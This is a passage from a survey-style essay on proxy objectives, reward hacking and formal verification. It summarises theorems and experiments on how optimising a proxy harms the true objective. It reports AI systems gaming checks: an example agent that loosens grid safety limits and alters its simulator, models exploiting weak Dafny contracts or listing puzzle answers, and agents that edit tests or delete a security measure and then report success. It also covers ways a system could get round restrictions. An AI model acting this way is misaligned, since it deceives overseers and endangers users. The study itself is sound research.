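| Taking resources from y | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Taking more | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

V rises at first and then falls. After x reaches 4, the proxy gains another quarter of a point while y loses two points. But if the world starts at (2, 2), where V is 4, the same end state is a slight improvement.

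Compactness holds in this example from any starting point, yet optimising the proxy from (2, 2) does some good. Neth therefore objects that the condition is too weak to explain why proxies fail. Compactness guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and here the bound of zero is too high. If y could fall to −10, x would still reach only 4.32, and V would end at about −5.7.

Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every V with a lower bound. Suppose someone replaces x + y with a function that ranks all states the same way but squeezes the values into the range between 0 and 1. If v is below 0, every state is now better than v, so the set in the definition contains all feasible states and extends downwards without limit. Compactness fails, although the system makes the same choices as before and people have the same reasons to regret them.

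Both objections are right, but the theorem is still useful. A proof that losses can be unlimited needs a V with no lower bound, and Compactness is the exact condition for that, but it doesn't suit the more ordinary question of whether people end up worse off than they started.

### Neth's balance conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that maximises V keeps some unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy pushes all unmentioned features to their minimum, so it can't produce a state that maximises V. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the status quo. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually lead to a worse state than doing nothing.

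In the two-feature example, the best feasible state with y at zero has V = 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds at (3, 3), where V is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where V is 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases. Neth also measures the loss from using a proxy. Maximising x loses about 2.4 compared with the best possible state, so measuring y as well and maximising V directly would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. Compared with the status quo, maximising x loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2).

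Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The earlier theorem establishes that optimising the proxy takes the feature to its minimum, and the condition adds that every such state is worse than the present. People can still argue about whether the condition holds in a particular case. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no number of papers could make up for work with no significance, Actual Balance holds and the department should expect to regret its target. The condition also only needs V to rank states, not to be a precise quantity, so some doubts about whether people have exact utility functions don't apply to it.

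These results describe where optimisation ends up, but not how fast it gets there. Neth acknowledges this, and also that the model doesn't include uncertainty. Even if designers know that Actual Balance holds, they don't know whether the decline will begin after a week or a century.

The same model contains some ways out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system can hold every unmentioned feature exactly where it is, a suitable proxy rises and falls with V. People can also keep changing the proxy. For this, they define a feature's *sensitivity* as

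(∂V/∂s) / (∂C/∂s),

which is roughly how much V a unit of resources buys when someone spends it on that feature. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, resources buy four times as much V through y as through x, so the designer should switch the proxy to y.

Changing the proxy isn't enough by itself, because a careless system could destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x before anyone reacted. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the system off immediately. Improvement is guaranteed only if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with its supervisors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach the best state by combining the two remedies, so that the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features and the system holds every other feature constant. Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this requires. Nobody can tell that y has become the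 more valuable feature without measuring y and its contribution to V.

### Proxies that can never mislead

One could ask for a stronger guarantee, that no increase in U ever comes with a decrease in V, at any stage of the search. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

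U(π) > U(π′) and V(π) < V(π′),

where U and V now stand for expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

Their introductory example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The ignored room is never worth more than a counted one |
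| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms really are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The kitchen is worth more than the attic and bedroom together |

A designer can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail that stays in. This condition is hard to check for human values, and it is no longer enough once the robot can act at random. For example, if the proxy ignores only the kitchen, cleaning the attic on half of all days scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The worse policy scores higher on the proxy, so a pair of rewards that was unhackable without random actions is now hackable.

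Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose the set of policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means some policy together with every small adjustment to its probabilities. Then two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of them is trivial and ranks all the policies equal. This is because expected reward is linear in a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each situation, so U and V each have a single direction of steepest increase. Unless those directions are the same, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

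It doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, since the set of these policies also contains an open set. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either.

Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The original theorem required only that two of the policies have different visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected it by adding the stronger condition. A set of two policies shows why the correction matters. If V prefers one of them, a proxy must either prefer the same one, and so rank them just as V does; prefer the other, which makes it hackable; or treat them as equal, which makes it trivial.

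A set of two policies can still be informative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. The proxy is then unhackable as long as it doesn't score the optimised policy higher than the reference when that policy is really worse. This is much easier to achieve than agreement on every pair of policies, and closer to what a designer needs to know.

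The general definition is very strict because a single reversal makes a pair hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the system is to encounter that reversal. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. Yet a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would still count as evidence that the dishwashing reward is hackable. They also stress that a hackable proxy needn't lead to hacking. Their theorem rules out a reward for a narrow task that is safe, in this strict sense, with respect to everything people value, but it doesn't estimate the damage.

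### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system for a fixed objective to be safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system achieves them. In their model, the true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1, and the system knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

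They compare its performance with two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the best expected reward from a policy chosen without information about the environment or what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected reward from competently maximising an objective unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They define a catastrophe as any performance below a chosen threshold between the two.

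Their more concrete example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes, neither of which an incompetent agent could have made, create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

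The theorem gives a lower bound on the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · [ t · log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)) ].

Here t is the safety threshold, and q, a primordial term, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The *attainability*, p, is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest p.

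The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence, and it grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. But the designer writes the objective without knowing which outcomes the environment will allow, so they have to supply about 1/p safe outcomes before one is likely to be attainable.

With t = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket comes to 2.33 bits. The result then depends entirely on attainability:

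| Attainability | Bits needed, at least | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 4.7 | Less than a byte |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion | 290 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 290 gigabytes |

A 290-kilobyte file is about as long as a short novel, which is not prohibitive. At one in a trillion, the designer would need the equivalent of a million such novels, all informative about what people want.

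Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. In the coding example, an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. But the bracket grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. Reducing q from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the bracket from 2.3 bits to about 9. For the bracket to reach a terabyte, q would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. q could conceivably be that small, since almost every possible terabyte of logs is gibberish, but the theorem's main assumption matters most in that case.

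### What if outcomes resemble each other?

The theorem treats the reward of each outcome as independent of the others, so a system that learned that one blackout was bad would learn nothing about the next. Real values have far more structure. A short rule, such as "the logs should look like those of a working grid", would exclude nearly all the gibberish at once, but the independence assumption allows no such rules.

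The enormous numbers come from assuming that human values are as hard to compress as random noise. If everyone agreed that the true reward was one of a billion candidate functions, thirty bits would be enough to identify it, however low the attainability.

Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with rewards that are identical within a group and independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching some member of a group. They argue that this would hardly help in the coding example. If the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are attainable under exactly the same conditions, reaching the group is no easier than reaching any one member.

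That second condition is implausible for broad groups. "The grid runs for a year without a blackout" covers a vast number of possible histories. A capable system almost certainly couldn't bring about a particular one in every detail, but it could very often bring about some history in the group. If it succeeded nine times in ten, the bound would fall to about 2.6 bits.

Three bits don't fully describe a safe grid. Outcomes without a blackout differ in ways that matter, and the agent that tampered with its simulator might have gone a year without one. Yudkowsky claims that value is complex, in the sense that many such distinctions don't follow from any short rule. The truth presumably lies between complete independence and a few broad groups, and Marklund and colleagues leave the more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. Until someone proves a bound for those, the theorem shows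 how a safe objective could need a prohibitive amount of information, but it doesn't show that human values require that much.

### Gains from limited capability

The same paper contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ choose at random among the best uninformed policies, and let the system choose a distribution P that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀).

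The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the system stays with P₀, and as λ grows, the system gives the proxy more weight. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive λ will let the system do better than the contemporary value. This requires only that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

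The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent noise. At very low pressure, the noise does no harm on average, and the scaled-down reward shifts probability towards better policies. The initial rate of improvement is proportional to the variance of true value among the policies in P₀.

The 1,000 plans from earlier behave in much the same way, although their proxy has one large flaw instead of independent noise. With the same random baseline, the formula gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(λU):

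| λ | Chance of the flawed plan | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the baseline) | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.0% | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 13.2 | −38 |

The safe range of λ is narrow. By λ = 0.2, the system already does slightly worse than picking at random. The gain within the safe range is also small compared with the 8.0 from best-of-10 sampling, because exponential weighting depends on how far the flawed plan's score exceeds the others, while best-of-n depends only on its rank.

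Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a good setting exists for some proxy, but it provides no method for finding that setting or for determining whether a given proxy is suitable. Marklund and colleagues suggest early stopping as a practical way to limit capability, and learning preferences during operation to avoid fixing the objective in advance.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a conclusion similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's using the economics of incentives. In their model, a task has N qualities, and an evaluator observes only K of them. The system divides a limited amount of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns to each. They prove that the system will put less effort into the unobserved qualities than its designers would choose. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural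 feature of any system optimised under finite evaluation, whatever the training method.

The proof requires a rule for how much weight the system gives each quality. Suppose the designers give a quality weight w and the evaluator rewards it with weight r. The system then acts on the weight

- a · r + (1 − a) · w if the evaluator observes the quality;
- (1 − a) · w if it doesn't.

The number a, which they call the *alignment gap*, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designers' own aims, drives behaviour.

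Under this rule, an unobserved quality always keeps a smaller fraction of its proper weight than an observed one. When effort is limited and returns diminish, a smaller relative weight leads to less effort. The assumption therefore already determines the direction of the result. Wang and Huang introduce the rule as an assumption about behaviour, separate from the five axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny. They also acknowledge that their main proposition is an instance of a result that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991.

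The proposition gives no minimum size for the distortion. Suppose two qualities are equally important but only one is observed, the amount of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and r = w. With an alignment gap of 0.5, the system spends 80 percent of its effort on the observed quality, and V is only 5 percent below the best possible. With a gap of 0.9, it spends 99 percent there, and V is 23 percent below. Distortion is unavoidable in both cases, but many designers would accept the smaller loss. Effort on an observed quality may also improve an unobserved one. For example, careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that this weakens the effect, though it doesn't remove it as long as the correlation is imperfect.

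One objection is that an evaluator could judge the whole result at once, without measuring each quality separately. Wang and Huang answer that a single overall score has only one dimension, so the system can optimise in only one direction and all the others are uncontrolled. This argument fails as stated because V is itself a single number in their model, so an evaluator that reported V exactly would have K = 1 and would direct effort perfectly. How well a score directs effort depends on whether it responds to each quality in the right proportion, which can't be determined by counting the evaluator's outputs.

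Wang and Huang add an argument about tools that isn't in the older economics. A system can go wrong in its use of each tool and of each pair of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 91 percent in the smaller system and 10 percent in the larger. The counting is sound, but it doesn't show that distortion must grow as coverage falls. Wang and Huang rely on their main proposition for that step, and it establishes only that some distortion exists. The number of unchecked interactions doesn't determine the harm, since thousands might matter very little and one might matter enormously.

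The most practical part of the paper is an index, calculated for each quality by dividing the system's weight on it by the designers' weight. Developers can estimate the index before deployment if they have access to the reward model's internals. If human raters reward pleasing answers more than the designers would, for example, the index predicts flattery. Wang and Huang propose experiments to test such predictions but don't report any.

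### Why proofs may not settle the extreme claim

A 5 percent loss is far from catastrophic, and none of these theorems proves the most extreme claim about misspecified objectives. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, call that claim *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. It holds that virtually any goal specification would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. The claim concerns the limit of unbounded optimisation, which real systems may never reach. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to test the usual argument for the claim, but they don't take a position on whether it is true.

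They explain the method with the example of a rocket. Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can be crude in many ways and still help settle their dispute, but it must include the Moon's motion.

The usual argument for extinction runs as follows. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to ground in physics. A system with a flawed goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, and people depend on those surroundings to survive. Restrictions on the system will fail if it is powerful enough. Kovarik and colleagues derive a requirement from each step:

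- The things people care about must not be basic building blocks of the model. An action labelled "harm" would assume away the difficulty of defining harm.
- The system must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The system must have some way round its restrictions. It might persuade other agents to act for it, copy itself, or tamper with safeguards that are part of its environment. The environment might also work in ways its designers don't know about.

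The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. Finally, to prove a theorem about it, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find strategies and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every requirement except this last one. Simple decision problems and some forms of poker meet it, but they lack much of what the argument is about.

The models in this section are simple. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system starts with a list of what people value, already divided into separate quantities, and a fixed cost function that it can't tamper with. Their theorem is good evidence about one step of the argument, competition for resources, but it can't be used to test the claim that a powerful system would get around its restrictions.

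Kovarik and colleagues infer that a rigorous evaluation might be exceedingly difficult, because each requirement makes a model harder to analyse. They don't prove that a model meeting every requirement would be too complex to solve, and they allow that researchers could split the argument into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. Experiments aren't an easy alternative, because a direct test would mean building a system that might be dangerous.

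If they are right, the lack of a proof that misspecified objectives lead to extinction is only weak evidence that such objectives don't. The same caution applies to proofs that a safeguard works, since a model simple enough for the proof may leave out the ways a strong optimiser would get around the safeguard.

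## Writing a specification that a machine can check

A specification can serve as a score for an optimiser to maximise or as a test that every output must pass. In the second use, a program called a *verifier* checks by proof whether an output meets the specification. A proof covers every case within the specification's scope, including cases nobody thought to try, so it seems to offer protection that a score can't. Software engineers have the most experience with such proofs.

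### What a verifier proves

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers give each piece of code a *contract* made up of preconditions, which limit the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which describe what must be true of the result. Dafny turns the program and its contract into logical statements and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them all, the program meets its contract on every allowed input, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone tries.

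*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract for a program that finds the largest number in a list of natural numbers. The postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, but doesn't require it to be in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it allows 100 and also 14, the sum. A program that added up the list would therefore pass verification with a valid proof.

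Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, separates the specification given, φ_given, from the one intended, φ_intended. Verification establishes that

verified(program) ⇒ the program satisfies φ_given,

and nothing follows about φ_intended. The contract is a proxy, U, with only two values, pass and fail. The proof shows that the program passes on every allowed input, but whether it achieves the true objective, V, depends on what the contract left out.

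This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and had them write both the program and its proof. Without special training, the models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 percent in Lean, a proof assistant.

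### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety of powerful AI on verification. Its framework has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the *safety specification* uses the terms of that model to define which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

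The world model is the main addition to ordinary software verification. A contract for a sorting program covers only inputs and outputs, but a rule against injuring pedestrians concerns the output's effects in the world. For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the road, the weather and how other road users behave, and the specification would contain traffic rules and limits on the risk of collision. While the car is moving, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption failed, a simpler backup controller, verified against a smaller set of rules, would take over.

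A proof about the world is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model will then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 90 percent over 1,000 steps and about 37 percent over 10,000.

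"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited safety properties are at level 3, and only level 7 encodes everything people might want in every context. The framework therefore doesn't depend on a complete formal account of human values.

It must also be possible to satisfy the specification completely. A system that has reached a pass mark has no reason to keep searching, unlike one whose score can always go higher. A pass mark therefore reduces optimisation pressure, but doesn't remove it. If very few outputs pass, finding one takes a strong search, which may find an output that exploits a flaw in the specification before it finds a good one. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that, because of Goodhart's law, a specification for a capable system may need to be highly accurate.

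### Are the world model and the values the hard parts?

Critics object that the framework assumes the things that are hardest to supply. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of software-testing tools, adds that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools to verify.

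The point about size applies less to a verifier that checks outputs. An AI that nobody can interpret could still propose a plan, and a much simpler program could check the proof that the plan is safe.

The point about the world is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can allow for a set of possible human actions, and the proof must then hold for each of them. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

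These replies establish less than the framework needs. An AI might predict people well enough to manipulate them even if no one can read its model of them, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or interpretability. Allowing for everything people might do keeps the proof valid but makes most useful actions hard to prove safe. If every approach relies on uncertain assumptions, researchers have reason to state them openly, but doing so doesn't make the resulting guarantee strong.

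A specification is hard to write even if one sets aside the philosophical objections to stating values at all. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

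The most practical reply is to verify narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. They think verifying such properties may be feasible even if their more ambitious plans fail. This seems right, but a narrower guarantee prevents less. A synthesiser that provably cannot make any sequence on a list may still make a dangerous one that the list omits. The proof can also leave out part of the machine, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

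The largest public effort based on these ideas has moved in the same direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple's leadership. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". It cancelled its plan to train specialised AI systems because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

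Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and is starting with cybersecurity, where verification has a good record. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the work of proof, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

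### Training a model to satisfy a verifier

Dalrymple suggested in the 2025 interview that AI companies could train models on feedback from a proof checker. Such feedback should be much harder to game than software tests, because a program must be correct in all cases to pass. Tan had tried something close to this by May 2026, in a master's thesis at MIT.

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, to fill in the missing parts of Dafny programs, given a description and a contract. The problems were Dafny versions of programming exercises from the APPS collection, taken from a benchmark that Tan co-authored with Bursuc and others. Tan used 618 of them for training and held out 265. The model made eight attempts at each training problem. An attempt scored 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if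 it changed the contract or instructed Dafny to skip a proof. Training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. Since programs could earn partial credit, between 53 and 58 percent of them must have passed verification at that peak.

Tan then read some of these programs. For a problem called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model wrote a program that always returned 0. For another, about the area of a farm, the contract defined a function that calculated the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model's program just called that function. Neither program changed its contract, so the check for tampering could not catch them.

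The two shortcuts have different consequences for someone who runs the programs. The farm program gives the right area, and the only failure was that the exercise didn't test whether the model could work out the formula. The other program gives a wrong answer with a valid proof.

This diagnosis is based on only five held-out problems, the ones whose outputs Tan logged throughout training. Those outputs show how the model could earn reward without doing the intended task, but not how much of the 0.581 it earned that way. The programs for these problems quickly became short and stopped changing between checkpoints. That fits Tan's explanation, although a model that had found a short, correct solution would also keep repeating it.

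Tan then tried to remove the bad contracts. Bursuc and colleagues had checked the quality of their full benchmark of 2,334 Dafny tasks, but they still found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions when they inspected a sample by hand. Some came from errors in translation, and others from human-written specifications that did not capture their descriptions. Tan used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to score each task for difficulty, faithfulness to its description and leakage of the answer, and kept 1,149. Tan kept 29 percent of the APPS tasks and 58 percent of the others. The filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, so these figures don't show how many contracts were bad.

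Training on the filtered tasks produced a lower and less stable reward. The reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The reward on the training tasks fell over the same period, so memorising the training set doesn't explain the decline. The filtered run also used different sources and a new answer format, so the difference between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the original success was hollow. In a later run, Tan used a larger model that could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times, and the share of tasks verified rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

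Other training methods have done much better. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave a model partial credit for each part of a proof that succeeded. A program that altered its contract scored lower than any honest partial attempt. The share of held-out programs that verified rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. These safeguards stop a model from changing the contract, so they can't repair one that was too weak from the start.

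Ma and colleagues also used something close to an independent judge, the hidden tests of real Python projects. Their SWE-Proof tasks come from bugs in those projects, and the share of held-out tasks verified rose from 56.3 to 100 percent. When the model also had to repair the project, its repairs passed the hidden tests for 72.5 percent of the bugs, up from 59.6 percent. The model therefore did improve, but by less than the proofs alone would suggest. Weak contracts may not be the reason for the difference, because the proofs are about a simplified version of the project's code, not the code that the repair changes.

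### Passing the check without finding the rule

Tan's shortcuts came from mistakes in individual contracts. A checker can also omit the same requirement from every task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with puzzles about trains. A model reads a list of trains, with their cars and whether they go east, and has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the correct directions.

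An answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name passes this check. To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, left their colours and other properties unchanged, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, so they counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check but failed the second.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced no shortcuts. The GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, whose developers had trained them with rewards from automatic checkers, produced them regularly. Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles, with 458 in the harder ten levels and 40 in the easier ten. They also increased with the amount of reasoning. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some shortcuts were hard to spot because the model had written the list as a rule, such as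 "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

The model families differ in many ways besides training, so this comparison can't show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model with the same method, one on the original check and the other on the renamed check. The model trained on the original check increasingly passed it while failing the renamed one. The other model showed almost no gap between the two checks.

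This is good evidence that a better formal specification can prevent one kind of gaming, at least for puzzles of this type. Helff and colleagues could write the better check because they knew what the shortcut looked like. A different shortcut might still pass. For example, an answer that described each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths would also just list the trains, but it would pass after the renaming as long as no westbound train matched.

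### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

Sometimes a task's tests contradict its description, so no honest solution can pass. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, creates this situation on purpose by changing the tests of programming tasks, so any agent that passes must have departed from the description. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, note that agents commonly edit the tests or hard-code the expected answers instead of reporting the contradiction. In one example they show, an agent given such a task deleted a security measure that the description explicitly asked it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

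SpecGuard tries to prove the contradiction before any agent starts work. One AI agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean. A separate agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them. Another agent writes a connector that matches each test to the specification. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, then determines whether any implementation f could satisfy both:

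¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f).

A proof of this statement is a certificate of conflict. In one example, the description requires the web framework Django to print years with four digits, so year 1 appears as 0001. The corrupted test expects 001. The specification calculates 0001, and Lean confirms that no program can produce both. When SpecGuard can't match the tests to the specification, it returns "inconclusive".

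Biyani and Dvijotham ran SpecGuard on 349 corrupted tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects. They also ran it on the uncorrupted versions to count false alarms.

| Model used | Conflicts detected | Certified by proof | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
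| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |

The best detection rate, 72.8 percent, and the best certification rate, 51.1 percent, come from different models. In cases of detection without a certificate, running the specification revealed a disagreement, but SpecGuard could not complete the proof.

GPT-5.6 Sol detected slightly more conflicts, 60.2 percent, when it simply judged each task five times and took a majority vote. But it labeled the other 39.8 percent of the corrupted tasks sound. SpecGuard's main advantage with this model is that it usually returns "inconclusive" when it doesn't find a conflict. A developer who held back the inconclusive tasks as well as those with detected conflicts would stop about 92 percent of the corrupted tasks, along with about 24 percent of the sound ones.

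The method also works outside the benchmark, though less often. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, a code-sharing site, SpecGuard found nine and certified eight of them. It wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

### What the failures show about translating intent

A certificate proves that two formal statements conflict, but those statements may be inaccurate translations of the description and the tests. An expert checked 60 certificates, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. The expert judged all 30 from the two Claude models faithful. The sample contained only certificates whose verdict was already known to be right, so it doesn't show how often a bad translation leads to a false alarm.

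In one certificate for the plotting library Matplotlib, the conflict was real and Lean's proof was valid, but the proof had nothing to do with the test. The corrupted test expected the program to raise an error, which the specification had no way to represent. The connector therefore reported that the test failed without checking what the test required.

The expert audit covered successes, but Biyani and Dvijotham also examined 99 wrong verdicts. They traced 69 percent of these to the connector, 20 percent to the specification and 8 percent to the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking. Giving SpecGuard the original tests as well, to show which one had changed, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's certification rate from 51.1 to 67.0 percent.

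SpecGuard's specification was provably equivalent to the human-written one for 180 of 187 simple, self-contained competition-style problems. This suggests that current models can translate a clear statement about a single function quite reliably. They have more trouble working out how the statement applies to a large project, where the meaning of a test may depend on stored data or earlier steps. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a wrong verdict in 27.4 percent of runs when a test depended on stored data, compared with 0.8 percent when the test depended only on explicit inputs.

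For 51 of the 349 tasks, there was nothing to translate, because the corrupted test concerned behaviour that the description didn't determine. The right result for these tasks is "inconclusive", yet GPT-5.6 Sol produced certificates in 32 percent of the runs. The model seems to have supplied an intention, perhaps a reasonable one, that nobody had stated. A formal specification of human values would face this problem far more often, because people leave much of what they want unsaid.

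### Checking the specification itself

The simplest check is whether a contract is vacuous, meaning that its precondition excludes every input or its postcondition allows every output. A verifier can often prove either automatically. This check would not have caught the flaw in Cowbell Packing, because "the result is not negative" does exclude some outputs. A designer could have caught it by submitting a program that always returns 0 and seeing it pass verification.

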